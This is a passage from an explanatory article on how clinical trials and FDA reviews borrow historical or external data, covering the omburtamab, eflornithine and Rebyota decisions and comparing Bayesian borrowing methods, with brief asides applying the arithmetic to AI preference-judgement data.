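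Tumour shrinkage could have provided evidence independent of the registry. In the second trial, Y-mAbs counted responses in seven of the 20 children with visible disease. A later scan confirmed only four of these, and the two radiologists who first read the scans had disagreed about every one. Some of the children had received radiotherapy or chemotherapy shortly before the first scan.

The committee voted 16 to 0 that Y-mAbs had not provided sufficient evidence of longer survival. Members cited the differences in treatment, the changes in care over time and the lack of a clear tumour response, according to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022). A few recommended target trial emulation, in which researchers specify the randomised trial they would ideally run, including who may enter and when follow-up starts, then apply those rules to existing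 records. The FDA refused approval on 1 December 2022, according to Reuters' *U.S. FDA declines to approve Y-mAbs's pediatric cancer drug* (2022). Y-mAbs said the agency had recommended a meeting to discuss the design of an adequate and well-controlled trial.

### Why eflornithine succeeded

In October 2023 the same committee considered eflornithine, another neuroblastoma drug tested without a randomised control group. Children take it as tablets for two years after their initial treatment, to reduce the risk of relapse. The FDA (2023) briefing document describes a comparison of 90 treated children with 270 controls. The hazard ratio for relapse, progression, a second cancer or death was 0.48, with a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.85.

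The controls came from ANBL0032, a large randomised trial of immunotherapy that had kept detailed records on each patient. Of the 90 treated children, 94% had received their immunotherapy in that trial, one to four months before joining the eflornithine study. The others had followed its protocol outside the trial. The two groups had therefore received much the same treatment until one began taking eflornithine, and follow-up for both was measured from the end of immunotherapy. This comparison comes much closer to meeting Pocock's conditions for acceptable past controls than the omburtamab comparison does.

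The control data for eflornithine were not especially recent. *Eflornithine (DFMO) for patients with high-risk neuroblastoma* (Bradford, 2023) reports that the controls finished immunotherapy between 2005 and 2016, and the treated children between 2012 and 2016. Drift may have affected this comparison too, since restricting the controls to the same years as the treated group moved the hazard ratio from 0.48 to 0.63. A correction for immortal time gave 0.54. When the FDA applied several corrections at once, 152 children remained and the ratio was 0.59, with an interval of 0.28 to 1.27.

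That interval also includes 1, so neither eflornithine's result nor omburtamab's was statistically significant. But eflornithine's estimate still clearly favoured the drug after the corrections, and the strictest analysis of overall survival gave a hazard ratio of 0.16, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.57. ANBL0032 also had 516 eligible controls with complete records, so the FDA could be selective and still have enough patients.

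The FDA then asked how large an unrecorded difference would have to be to explain the result. If some characteristic multiplies the rate of relapse or death by k, the corrected hazard ratio is:

observed ratio × (1 + (k − 1) × share of controls affected) / (1 + (k − 1) × share of treated children affected)

Earlier research had linked household poverty to a rate 1.9 times as high. If 70% of the controls but only 35% of the treated children were poor, the ratio would rise from 0.48 to about 0.59. Even if all of the controls and none of the treated children were poor, it would rise to only 0.91.

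The same formula gives a much less reassuring result for omburtamab. None of the registry children received craniospinal irradiation, compared with about 95% of the trial children. If going without it raised the death rate by two-thirds, that alone would explain the FDA's initial hazard ratio of 0.62. Nobody knows whether the effect is that large, but the committee could not rule it out.

Eflornithine also had support from experiments in which it prevented or delayed tumours in two kinds of mice. The committee voted 14 to 6 that the evidence was sufficient, and the FDA approved the drug on 13 December 2023. The agency had never before relied on a single externally controlled trial as the main evidence for a cancer drug. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023) record that many members worried about setting a precedent, and that members disagreed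 about whether a randomised trial was still feasible. The FDA had originally asked for one. Its reviewers thought a randomised trial might have been possible at the start, but had become difficult to run once the results of the uncontrolled study were published.

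## How trial statisticians set the weight of old data

In the omburtamab case, the result depended on which past patients the analyst included. Statisticians have proposed many ways to give old data partial weight instead. Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, counted 218 methods in 159 papers. Of these, 184 are Bayesian: the analyst turns the old data into a prior (a set of probabilities for the possible true values) and updates it with the new data. Statisticians use the term prior-data conflict when the prior and the new results clash. Of the Bayesian methods, 164 use dynamic borrowing, in which the weight of the old data depends on how well they agree with the new data. The other 20 use a weight fixed in advance.

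These methods come from clinical trials, but the arithmetic for finding the best weight applies to any average, including the share of judges who prefer one answer.

### The best weight for a given drift

Suppose an analyst has n new records and n0 old ones, and single records in both sets vary around their mean with variance σ². The old mean differs from the current one by a drift of δ. The analyst knows the size of the drift but not its direction, since otherwise the analyst could simply subtract it. Each old record counts as a fraction a of a new one, so together the old records count as m = a × n0 new ones. The average squared error of the combined estimate is:

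(nσ² + m²(σ²/n0 + δ²)) / (n + m)²

In the numerator, nσ² comes from chance in the new data, and the rest comes from chance in the old data and from drift. Increasing m makes the numerator larger, but it also makes the denominator larger, which is the benefit of borrowing. The error is smallest when m(σ²/n0 + δ²) = σ². Solving for m and dividing by n0 gives the best weight:

a = 1 / (1 + n0δ²/σ²)

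Gravestock and Held (2018), in *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes*, show that giving old data a weight of a amounts to assuming that the old study has a random bias with variance (σ²/n0)(1/a − 1). Setting this variance equal to δ² gives the formula above.

The best weight does not depend on the number of new records. At that weight, the squared error simplifies to σ²/(n + m), the same as n + m new records would give without the old data. The old data are therefore worth m new records, and statisticians call m the effective sample size. Because m = n0 / (1 + n0δ²/σ²), it stays below σ²/δ² however many old records there are.

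For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, σ² is 0.25. If the drift is 5 percentage points, σ²/δ² is 0.25/0.0025, or 100. At the best weight, 100 old records are worth 50 new ones, 1,000 are worth 91 and 10,000 are worth 99, so old records beyond the first thousand or so add almost nothing.

Giving a large set of old data too much weight loses most of the benefit of using it. With 100 new records, 1,000 old ones and a 5-point drift, the typical error is 5.0 points if the analyst ignores the old data, 3.6 points at the best weight of 0.09, and 4.8 points at full weight. At full weight, adding the 1,000 old records reduces the error only as much as adding nine new ones would.

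By contrast, *Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Extrapolation of Treatment Effects* (Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues, 2025) calculates one version of effective sample size from how much borrowing narrows the final range of uncertainty. By that measure, the old store at full weight would still count as 1,000 records.

### Why the drift is hard to measure

The analyst does not know δ and has to estimate it from the gap between the old and new averages. Even if there is enough old data to make its average exact, the new average has a standard error (its typical error from chance) of σ/√n. For a test at the usual 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting a drift, the drift must be about 2.8 standard errors. The analyst therefore needs about 2.8² × σ²/δ² new records, which is about 7.84 times the most that the old data could be worth.

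| Drift | Upper limit on what the old data are worth | New records needed to detect the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 625 new records | 4,900 |
| 5 points | 100 new records | 784 |
| 10 points | 25 new records | 196 |
| 20 points | 6 new records | 49 |

These figures assume an unlimited number of old records. With 1,000 old records, detecting a 5-point drift would take about 3,600 new ones. With 784 or fewer, no number of new records would be enough, because random error in the old average alone could hide the drift.

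This limits what dynamic borrowing can achieve, because the new data best show the right weight when that weight matters least. An analyst with 784 new records can detect a 5-point drift fairly reliably, but borrowing old data worth 100 more records would reduce the typical error by only 6%. With 100 new records, the same borrowing could reduce the error by up to 29%, but the analyst would detect the drift only 17% of the time, compared with a 5% false alarm rate when there is no drift.

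Galwey (2016), in *Supplementation of a clinical trial by historical control data*, raises a similar doubt. He expresses the discount as the variance of a bias, and argues that comparing old with new data estimates that variance poorly. An analyst who makes no strong assumption about the variance may gain little or nothing from the old data. One old study and one new study provide only one observed gap, which is too little to estimate a variance well. If the gap is 5 points and both averages are exact, a 95% interval for the typical drift between such studies runs from about 2 points to more than 100.

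Galwey recommends comparing the error under several assumed values of the variance. He applies this to trials in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, and finds that different assumptions can lead to very different conclusions. An AI developer may be better placed than a trialist to estimate this variance. If the developer asked new judges about 50 old pairs of answers and measured each share precisely, the 50 gaps between old and new shares could give an estimate of the typical drift to within about 25%.

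### Weights based on the observed gap

Test-then-pool is the simplest kind of dynamic borrowing. The analyst tests whether the old and new results differ, discards the old data if the difference is statistically significant, and otherwise pools them at full weight with the new data. The test's significance level controls how often the analyst borrows.

In the invented comparison of a cautious and a direct answer, 70 of 100 old judges chose the cautious one. If 20 of 40 new judges choose it, the difference is significant at the 5% level, so the analyst uses only the new data and estimates 50%. If 22 choose it, the difference is not significant, so the analyst pools the data and estimates 66%, a change of 16 points caused by two judges. The test also misses most moderate drifts. If the true drift were 10 points, an analyst with these sample sizes would still pool about 80% of the time.

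Another version starts by assuming that the old and new data differ, and the analyst pools them only if the data show that the gap is smaller than a chosen margin. Small samples can rarely show this, so a strict margin rules out nearly all borrowing. But a loose margin allows the analyst to pool old data that have drifted.

With a fixed power prior, the analyst avoids sudden jumps by choosing the weight before anyone sees the new results. The best-weight formula shows how much drift that choice assumes. For 100 old judgements, the best weight is 0.5 if the drift is about 5 points, but about 0.04 if the drift is 25 points. The method fails when the assumed drift is wrong, because the weight stays the same however badly the new data conflict with the old.

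The weight can instead be estimated from the data. In the empirical Bayes version, the analyst chooses the weight under which the old data would have best predicted the new results. If D is the gap between the two averages, the formula that Kopp-Schneider and colleagues use becomes, in the notation above:

a = (σ²/n0) / (max(D², σ²/n + σ²/n0) − σ²/n)

This is the best-weight formula with δ² replaced by an estimate, which is D² minus the amount expected from chance alone, or zero if the result is negative. The old data get full weight unless the gap is larger than its standard error.

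With 100 old judgements and 40 new ones, that threshold is about 9 points. If 25 of the new judges choose the cautious answer, the old data get full weight. If 22 do, the weight is about 0.15, and if 18 do, it is 0.04 and the estimate is 47.5%. Gravestock and Held observe that estimated weights tend to be either large or small, which makes the method behave somewhat like test-then-pool. Both methods can also miss drift. With a true drift of 10 points, this one would still give the old data full weight more than 40% of the time.

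Gravestock and Held's example of antibiotic treatment for patients on ventilators shows how unstable such weights can be. A trial was meant to recruit 70 control patients but stopped at 34, of whom 18 were cured. Three earlier trials had similar control treatments. Estimating a weight for each earlier trial separately gave 1.00, 0.12 and 0.51. Estimating the three weights jointly gave 1, 0 and 0, and estimating a single shared weight gave 0.25. When the outcome was death instead of cure, the first trial's separate weight fell from 1.00 to 0.22 and the second's rose from 0.12 to 1.00. Each trial's patients were the same for both outcomes, so these weights are a poor guide to how relevant an old trial is overall.

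A fully Bayesian version, the normalised power prior, gives the weight a probability distribution and updates it with the new data. This avoids relying on a single estimate of the weight, but the weight may barely change when the old and new data conflict. Fauvel and colleagues simulated a trial of botulinum toxin with 117 patients per arm. The old data counted as 106 patients per arm when the treatment worked as well as before, and as 91 when it did not work at all.

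### Models in which the old and new values can differ

A power prior discounts the old evidence but assumes that the old and new studies measure the same value, while a commensurate prior allows the two values to differ. The analyst assumes that the new value varies around the old one with a drift variance of v, so before any new data, the variance for the new value is σ²/n0 + v. If v were known, the commensurate prior would be equivalent to a power prior with the best weight for δ² = v.

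The analyst does not know v, so they give it a prior of its own, which the new data update. Since a single gap gives little information about v, this second prior largely sets the weight. The effect of a given prior also depends on the units of the outcome. One setting that Fauvel and colleagues recommend implies a typical drift of roughly half a unit. That may be reasonable for a score on a clinical scale, but for a proportion it means a drift of about 50 percentage points and therefore almost no borrowing.

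With several past trials, the analyst can estimate the drift variance from how much those trials differ from one another. The meta-analytic predictive prior assumes that the true values in all the trials, including the new one, are exchangeable and vary around a common mean with variance v. Statisticians call such a model hierarchical, and the FDA accepted a hierarchical analysis when it approved the gut treatment Rebyota. If past trial i has n_i patients, the variance of the prior for the new value is:

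1 / Σ(1 / (σ²/n_i + v)) + v

The first part is uncertainty about the common mean, which shrinks as trials accumulate. The final v remains no matter how much old data there is, because the new trial itself deviates from the mean. This term produces the same kind of upper limit as the best-weight formula.

The number of past trials matters more than their size. Suppose the analyst knows that trials typically differ from the common mean by 5 points. Then 500 past patients from five equal trials are worth 71 new ones, but 500 from a single trial are worth only 45. With unlimited patients in each trial, these figures would rise only to 83 and 50. In *Historical controls*, Senn, Collignon and Schritz also argue for treating past controls as clusters and emphasizing the number of trials. Their example is TARGET, an arthritis trial of more than 18,000 patients whose two sub-studies tested the same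 new drug against different older ones. They argue that using one sub-study's controls for the other would in practice be much better than using any historical controls, but still not good enough.

The model fails when there are too few past trials to estimate v, or when the new trial differs from all of them in a way that they do not differ from one another. The robust mixture prior is a safeguard against the second problem. The analyst gives the prior built from past trials a weight w, and gives the remaining 1 − w to a vague prior that allows for almost any value. The new data then update the weight:

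updated w = w × P_old / (w × P_old + (1 − w) × P_vague)

Here P_old is the probability of the new results if the prior from past data is right, and P_vague is their probability under the vague prior. In the invented comparison, the prior from past data can be based on the 100 old judgements, and the vague prior can treat every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If the analyst starts with a weight w of 0.5 and 18 of the 40 new judges choose the cautious answer, the weight falls to about 0.10 and the estimate is 47%. If 26 choose it, the weight rises to about 0.80.

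The result still depends on the starting weight. An analyst who began at 0.9 would end at about 0.49 after the 18 out of 40, with an estimate of 54%, so the two analysts would disagree about which answer most people prefer. If the vague prior spreads its probability over too wide a range, it gives any particular result very little probability, and the old data keep their weight even when the new data conflict with them. *Principled Type I Error Rate Inflation in Two-Arm Clinical Trial Designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite problem with a common vague prior, which carries as much information as one patient and centres on the old mean. This prior keeps pulling the estimate towards the old result, and with extreme conflict the type I error rate can reach 100%.

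### Why borrowing cannot usually raise power for free

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Trialists often hope that borrowing past data will raise power without raising the type I error rate, the chance of finding an effect that does not exist. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) proved that this is impossible under strict error control whenever there is a uniformly most powerful test, which is a test with the highest possible power against every real effect for a given type I error rate.

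The old results are fixed by the time the new trial runs, so any borrowing method amounts to a list of new results that would count as success. The type I error rate is the chance of getting a result on that list when the treatment does not work, and power is the chance of getting one when it does. A most powerful test already uses the list with the highest power for its error rate, so a borrowing method can have more power than that test only if it also has a higher error rate.

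Kopp-Schneider and colleagues simulated a trial with 25 new patients, 20 past patients and an outcome with a standard deviation of 1. Without borrowing, the treatment passes if the new patients' average is above 0.39. This pass mark gives a type I error rate of 2.5% and a power of 70.5% to detect a true effect of 0.5. If the past patients averaged exactly 0.5, giving them half weight lowers the pass mark to 0.26, which raises power to 88% but also raises the type I error rate to 9.4%. A test without borrowing that allows a 9.4% error rate has the same pass mark and power. If a regulator insists on 2.5%, the pass mark returns to 0.39 and the past data no longer affect the decision.

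Estimating the weight from the data limits the damage but does not remove it. In the same setting, a fixed weight can push the type I error rate towards 100% if the old results are favourable enough, while the empirical Bayes weight kept it at or below about 21%. Dynamic borrowing can also reduce power. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues give an artificial example with 1,000 old patients whose average was 0.1. If the new average is 0.2, it agrees well enough for the old data to get full weight, and the treatment passes. If the new average is 0.4, the conflict removes most of the old data, but the rest pull the estimate down and the treatment fails, although it would have passed without borrowing.

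In a trial that borrows only controls, the type I error rate also depends on the new controls' true outcomes. If they do better than past controls, borrowing makes the control group look worse than it is and the treatment look better. Calderazzo and colleagues note that with a fixed prior, the error rate can approach 100% as this difference grows. If the difference is small, borrowing can both lower the error rate and raise power. Strict control of the error rate rules out this gain because it must also hold for control values that the old data make very unlikely.

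A Bayesian can object that such values deserve little attention. Calderazzo and colleagues find that if the true control value follows the distribution suggested by the old data, full borrowing keeps the average type I error rate at 2.5% and gives higher power than no borrowing. The disagreement is about whether to trust that distribution enough to average over it, and the transplant and omburtamab cases give regulators reason to be cautious.

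### Choosing the extra error openly

Borrowing can raise the type I error rate, so one approach is to decide in advance how large an increase to accept. Calderazzo and Kopp-Schneider do this for single-group trials in *Robust Incorporation of Historical Information with Known Type I Error Rate Inflation* (2022). They calculate the error rate without borrowing and with full borrowing, then choose a rate between the two. If the rates were 2.5% and 9.4%, a borrowing weight of one half would give about 6%. The weight can also depend on the new data, with an upper limit on the error rate.

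For trials that borrow past controls, Calderazzo and colleagues calculate the significance level at which an ordinary test would reach the same decision as the Bayesian analysis. This level changes with the observed average of the new controls. If it falls outside a chosen range, they replace it with the nearest limit. In their simulations the range is 1% to 7.5%, and the type I error rate stays within it whatever the true control value. The lower limit protects power when conflict between the old and new controls would otherwise make the test too strict. A second version also discards the old data once the gap between old and new controls passes a chosen threshold.

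A cap on the false approval rate reflects a judgement about how much worse it is to approve a bad treatment than to miss a good one. In the decision theory that Calderazzo and colleagues use, a 2.5% level is appropriate if a false approval is 39 times as bad as a missed treatment. At 7.5%, the ratio is about 12. They suggest that the company and the regulator should agree on the limits, because statistics cannot determine how harmful a false approval is.

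The plan for Tigris, a trial of a blood-filtering treatment for septic shock, used a prior that favoured the treatment, based on an earlier trial called EUPHRATES. According to *Bayesian methods*, the researchers openly accepted a false-positive chance above 5% in exchange for more power. They rejected a stricter threshold for success because it would have cancelled that gain.

### The methods compared in simulation

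Fauvel and colleagues tested 14 methods, in 56 versions with different settings, on six pairs of published trials in adults and younger patients. The treatments included botulinum toxin for muscle stiffness, dapagliflozin for diabetes and mepolizumab for asthma. They kept the old result fixed and simulated new trials that were the same size as the old trial, or a half, a quarter or a sixth of its size. They set the true effect in the new trials to the old estimate, half of it, or zero. They ran 10,000 simulated trials per scenario, except for yes-or-no outcomes, where they calculated the results exactly.

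The simulations agree with the 2019 proof on power. Fauvel and colleagues compared each method with an ordinary test that had the same actual type I error rate, and 93.6% of the comparisons differed in power by less than one percentage point. Losses reached 30 points, and nearly all the large losses came from test-then-pool and other methods that set the weight by a test or threshold on the observed conflict. The largest gain was 11 points, for a method that sets the weight from the result of an equivalence test. This gain depended on the assumed response rate in the control group, and fell below 2 points when that rate could vary by 5 points and the ordinary test was allowed the resulting error rate.

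Borrowing helped more with estimating the effect's size. The table shows each method's median squared error divided by the error without borrowing, so values below 1 are improvements. The last column shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true value when the new effect was zero.

| Method | Same effect | Half the effect | No effect | Intervals containing the truth, no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
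| No borrowing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
| Full pooling | 0.08 | 0.72 | 2.66 | 4% |
| Test-then-pool (difference test) | 0.59 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 78% |
| Fixed power prior | 0.20 | 0.66 | 1.78 | 55% |
| Empirical Bayes power prior | 0.36 | 0.86 | 1.22 | 78% |
| Normalised power prior | 0.23 | 0.61 | 1.58 | 78% |
| Commensurate prior | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 94% |
| Robust mixture prior | 0.27 | 0.76 | 1.35 | 88% |

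The commensurate prior looks safest, partly because it borrowed so little. In the botulinum toxin simulation with 117 patients per arm, it added the equivalent of 22 to 24 patients per arm when the old and new effects agreed, and about 15 when the new effect was zero. The empirical Bayes power prior added 202 and 132 in the same two cases. The commensurate prior's safety also depended on its settings, since its squared error could reach about 2.5 times the error without borrowing when the prior on the drift variance was vaguest.

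The medians in the table mix cautious and bold settings, so Fauvel and colleagues also compared versions with similar type I error rates, in the case where the new effect was half the old one. The commensurate and fixed power priors then came closest to the lowest squared error of any version. The robust mixture prior's error was typically 31% above that lowest value, and test-then-pool did much worse. The fixed power prior did less well in the asthma and multiple sclerosis examples, where its error was 24% to 31% above the lowest.

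A fixed weight can beat one that responds to the data because chance affects the observed gap between the old and new averages. When there is real drift, some new samples happen to fall close to the old average, and test-then-pool then pulls the estimate even further from the truth. Other samples happen to fall on the far side of the truth and look like evidence of conflict, so the analyst discards the old data just when they would have corrected the error. A fixed weight avoids this, although its intervals can still be badly wrong when the conflict is large.

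For most methods, borrowing reduced the squared error only if the drift was less than about 1.5 standard errors of the new estimate. The limit was about 1.0 for test-then-pool and about 2.2 for the commensurate prior. With the 40 new judgements in the invented comparison, 1.5 standard errors is about 12 points. Even with unlimited old data, a test would detect a drift that large only about a third of the time. Fauvel and colleagues therefore advise justifying the choice of method with outside evidence that the old and new effects are similar. Where the old data are highly relevant and some extra type I error is acceptable, they suggest a fixed weight of at most 0.25.

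## Rebyota: an approval that rested on borrowed data

Doctors give Rebyota, a liquid made from the stool of screened donors, as a single enema to prevent repeat infections with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. These infections cause severe diarrhoea and are associated with 15,000 to 30,000 deaths a year in the United States. Antibiotics control them but also kill the harmless gut bacteria that keep *C. difficile* in check, so a patient who recovers may soon fall ill again. According to the FDA's briefing document for its advisers, 10% to 30% of patients have a recurrence after a first infection, and about 65% after three.

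The FDA approved Rebyota in 2022 based on an analysis that combined a large phase 3 trial with a smaller phase 2 trial. Unlike the omburtamab comparison, both trials randomly assigned patients to the treatment or a placebo, and neither the patients nor the staff who followed them up knew which one each patient had received.

### One large trial instead of two

The manufacturer, Rebiotix, randomly assigned 133 patients in its phase 2 trial to two doses, two placebo enemas, or one of each. Of the 44 patients assigned to one dose and one placebo, 25 (57%) had no recurrence in the eight weeks after treatment, compared with 19 of the 44 assigned to two placebos (43%). A difference this size could easily arise by chance, so Rebiotix planned two phase 3 trials of about 300 patients each.

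Recruitment was difficult, partly because of the FDA's policy. In 2013 the agency announced that it would not enforce its usual rules for experimental treatments when doctors gave stool transplants after standard treatment had failed. Patients could therefore get a similar treatment without risking a placebo. The first phase 3 trial needed 44 hospitals and clinics and more than two and a half years to enrol 289 patients. Rebiotix expected the second to be just as slow, and the FDA agreed to a single trial that borrowed data from phase 2.

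The planned trials might have been too small anyway. If the true success rates were those later seen in phase 3, a trial with two equal groups would have needed nearly 900 patients for an 80% chance of a significant result. Recruiting them at the pace of the first trial would have taken about eight years.

### How the model joined the two trials

Khanna, Assi and colleagues (2022), in *Efficacy and Safety of RBX2660 in PUNCH CD3*, report the phase 3 results, using Rebyota's code name. Khanna, Assi and colleagues, in *RBX2660 for the Prevention of Recurrent Clostridioides difficile Infection*, a supplement to that paper, describe the hierarchical model. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For each trial s:

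log-odds of success on placebo = α_s

log-odds of success on Rebyota = α_s + θ_s

Here α_s is how well patients in that trial do without the drug, and θ_s is what the drug adds. The model assumes that the two values of α come from one common distribution and the two values of θ from another, so it borrows information about both the placebo success rate and the treatment effect. Before any data were included, the model gave the most weight to a placebo success rate near 50% and no treatment effect.

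The borrowing was dynamic, and Rebiotix calculated that at the first interim analysis phase 2 could add the equivalent of between 0 and 86 patients, 86 being the total in the two borrowed groups. Rebiotix already knew the phase 2 results when it fixed the model, but it did so before recruitment ended and before anyone compared the phase 3 groups.

The measure of success was the posterior probability that Rebyota was better than placebo, which is the probability given the data. The FDA and Rebiotix set two thresholds. A probability above 0.9993275 could count as two successful trials, and a probability above 0.9750338 would count as one. The thresholds aren't round numbers because they were adjusted for two interim analyses, at which the trial could have stopped early. Without borrowing, they correspond to type I error rates of 0.125% and 2.5%.

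### Where the extra evidence came from

In phase 3, 126 of 177 patients on Rebyota (71.2%) had no recurrence within eight weeks, compared with 53 of 85 on placebo (62.4%). With the borrowed data included, the estimates were 70.6% and 57.5%. This raised the estimated benefit from 8.8 percentage points to 13.1, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 24.0. The posterior probability that Rebyota was better than placebo was 0.991, which met the lower threshold but not the higher one.

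All of the increase came from the placebo estimate, which fell by 4.9 points because only 44.2% of the phase 2 placebo group had succeeded. The estimate for Rebyota fell by 0.6 points. The placebo estimate is about what a weighted likelihood would give if each phase 2 placebo patient counted as 0.7 of a phase 3 patient. Judging by how much the interval narrowed, borrowing added about as much information as 70 extra patients, out of 82 available. Dynamic borrowing therefore did little to discount the phase 2 data, despite an 18-point gap between the placebo groups.

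Phase 3 alone would have missed both thresholds. With flat priors, which treat every success rate as equally likely beforehand, the probability that Rebyota is better is about 0.92. This figure, calculated here from the published counts, agrees with the conventional test in the supplement by Khanna and colleagues, which gave a two-sided p-value of 0.15. If borrowing had narrowed the uncertainty but left the estimated benefit at 8.8 points, the probability would have been about 0.94, still too low.

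The table compares the company's two analyses with rough calculations by other methods.

| Analysis | Placebo | Rebyota | Difference | Probability that Rebyota is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 3 alone (calculated) | 62.4% | 71.2% | 8.8 points | 0.92 |
| Empirical Bayes weight for each group (calculated) | 60.8% | 69.9% | 9.1 points | 0.94 |
| Average of the two trials' differences, weighted by precision (calculated) | – | – | 11.6 points | 0.984 |
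| Company's model, original plan | 58.1% | 70.4% | 12.3 points | 0.986 |
| Company's model, aligned definitions | 57.5% | 70.6% | 13.1 points | 0.991 |
| Full pooling of patients (calculated) | 56.3% | 69.9% | 13.7 points | 0.994 |

The empirical Bayes method would have given each phase 2 placebo patient about a fifth of the weight of a phase 3 one, and the result would have fallen short of the lower threshold. A test-then-pool rule would have been even less stable. The difference between the two placebo groups has a p-value of 0.0504, so a test at the 5% level would barely have allowed pooling. If one more phase 3 placebo patient had stayed well, the rule would have discarded all the phase 2 placebo data.

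Of these calculations, the weighted average supports the company's case best, because it passes the lower threshold without mixing patients from different trials. It compares treated patients only with placebo patients in the same trial, then combines the two differences. Its estimate is still 1.5 points lower than the company model's, most likely because the model also borrowed the placebo rate.

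Full pooling can also show a benefit that doesn't exist. Phase 3 had twice as many patients on Rebyota as on placebo, while the groups borrowed from phase 2 were nearly equal in size. Phase 2 patients therefore make up 34% of the pooled placebo group but only 18% of the pooled Rebyota group. If Rebyota did nothing, and 44.2% of all phase 2 patients and 62.4% of all phase 3 patients avoided a recurrence, pooling would still show a benefit of 2.8 points, because a larger share of the placebo patients came from the trial with worse results.

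### Aligning the definitions before borrowing

While reviewing the application, the FDA noticed that the two trials defined success slightly differently. It asked that, before borrowing data, Rebiotix align the definition of success, the length of follow-up and the rules for which patients to include.

The first two did not change the counts. Rebiotix replied that the definitions of success differed only in wording. Follow-up had been a week longer in phase 2 because patients received two enemas a week apart and the eight weeks began after the second. The company reported that no treatment had failed in the ninth week, so excluding that week did not change the counts.

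The rules on which patients to include did matter. The main phase 3 analysis left out patients who dropped out early for reasons unrelated to *C. difficile*, but counted those who left because of symptoms as failures. The equivalent phase 2 analysis had left out everyone who dropped out before the outcome was known, whatever the reason, as well as patients who turned out not to meet the entry requirements.

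Rebiotix originally planned to borrow data from the phase 2 group meant to include everyone randomised, even when the phase 3 analysis defined its patient group differently. The company later found that it had wrongly left six untreated patients out of that phase 2 group. It kept the faulty data in its planned analysis because the statistical plan specified them, and also reported a corrected version.

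For the aligned analysis, Rebiotix applied the phase 3 rules to the phase 2 patients and matched each analysis to its counterpart:

| Phase 3 analysis | Borrowed single-dose successes, before and after | Estimated benefit, before and after | Posterior probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 25 of 42, then 25 of 39 | 12.3, then 13.1 points | 0.986, then 0.991 |
| All treated patients | 25 of 42, then 25 of 43 | 12.5, then 12.2 points | 0.987, then 0.986 |
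| Patients who followed the protocol | 25 of 42, then 25 of 37 | 13.7, then 15.3 points | 0.991, then 0.997 |

There were 25 successes in every analysis, but the success rate after alignment ranged from 58% to 68% because the number of patients in the denominator changed. The benefit grew in two analyses and shrank slightly in the third, and no result crossed either threshold. Alignment might have mattered much more if the original result had been closer to a threshold.

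The same problem can arise with preference data. Suppose 120 people had seen the two answers about blood pressure tablets, and the developer had discarded the responses of the 20 who could not choose. The recorded 70% would be the share of the 100 who had a preference. If a new project reports the share of everyone asked, the comparable old figure is 70 out of 120, or 58%. A developer who overlooked this would see 12 points of drift even if nobody had changed their mind.

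### The case for borrowing

The phase 2 trial is much better evidence than most historical data. It tested the same product at the same dose, came from the same company and had its own randomised placebo group. About 46% of the patients in each trial were 65 or older, and nearly 90% had taken vancomycin alone for the infection that qualified them for the trial. The FDA concluded that the trials were "generally exchangeable" but not identical, so it preferred dynamic borrowing to full pooling.

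Ignoring phase 2 would also have meant discarding relevant randomised evidence about a serious disease when a second trial was hard to run. The weighted average suggests that the case for some benefit does not depend entirely on the company's model. Related treatments provide some further support. Khanna and colleagues cite a phase 3 trial in which SER-109, a stool-based treatment taken by mouth, significantly reduced recurrences. But an earlier trial of SER-109 found no significant difference, possibly because the dose was too low or some patients did not have the infection.

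### The case against

Doctors could have predicted the difference between the placebo groups. Phase 2 generally required at least two recurrences, while phase 3 required only one, and about a third of phase 3 patients had had only one. Each recurrence makes another more likely, so one would expect the phase 2 placebo group to do worse. That is a reason to doubt that the placebo rates were exchangeable, even if the treatment effect was similar in both trials. The FDA's alignment did not change who had been eligible, and the model had no term for the number of recurrences. Adjusting for that number first, as Pan recommends when the mix of patients differs, would have addressed the problem more directly than discounting.

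Khanna and colleagues suggest this difference as one explanation for the unexpectedly high placebo success rate in phase 3. Another is that the genetic test used for most patients can be positive in people whose diarrhoea has a different cause and who may recover without treatment. But the same test was common in phase 2, so this explains less of the gap between the trials.

Phase 2 results also tend to be too favourable, because companies usually continue only with treatments that look promising, and some of those look promising by luck. The phase 2 benefit was 19.9 points after alignment, more than twice the 8.8 points in phase 3. The gap could be due to chance, but if luck inflated the phase 2 result, borrowing carries some of that excess into the new estimate.

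The lower threshold was also less strict than it looked. It corresponds to a type I error rate of 2.5% only if the analyst borrows nothing. With the weighted average, the phase 2 result would have reduced the phase 3 benefit needed for success from about 12.3 points to 7.5. A treatment with no effect would reach 7.5 points about 12% of the time. The company's model would have a different error rate, because the amount it borrowed depended on the results, but the proof by Kopp-Schneider and colleagues gives no reason to expect more power without a higher type I error rate.

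Finally, phase 2 could not separately confirm the result, because the main analysis had already used its data. The FDA agreed to treat the combined evidence from the two trials as one successful trial, and the probability was below the level at which it could have counted as two.

The size of the benefit was also uncertain. In *FDA Review of Effectiveness and Safety*, Adewuni and Gao (2022) gave the advisers the model's probabilities that the benefit exceeded certain thresholds, which were 0.978 for 2 percentage points, 0.930 for 5 and 0.715 for 10. A reader who thinks an enema of donated stool is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one recurrence per 10 patients treated would find the 0.715 unconvincing.

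The advisers voted 13 to 4 that the evidence of effectiveness was adequate, and 12 to 4, with one abstention, that the evidence of safety was adequate. FDA's *Summary Minutes 176th Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2022) record that some members were concerned about the small number of patients behind the Bayesian interval. Others found the result persuasive enough given the recruitment problem and the seriousness of the disease, and thought even a modest benefit could matter to patients who had run out of options. Members broadly agreed that the company should keep studying both effectiveness and safety after approval.

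### What the FDA now asks of borrowers

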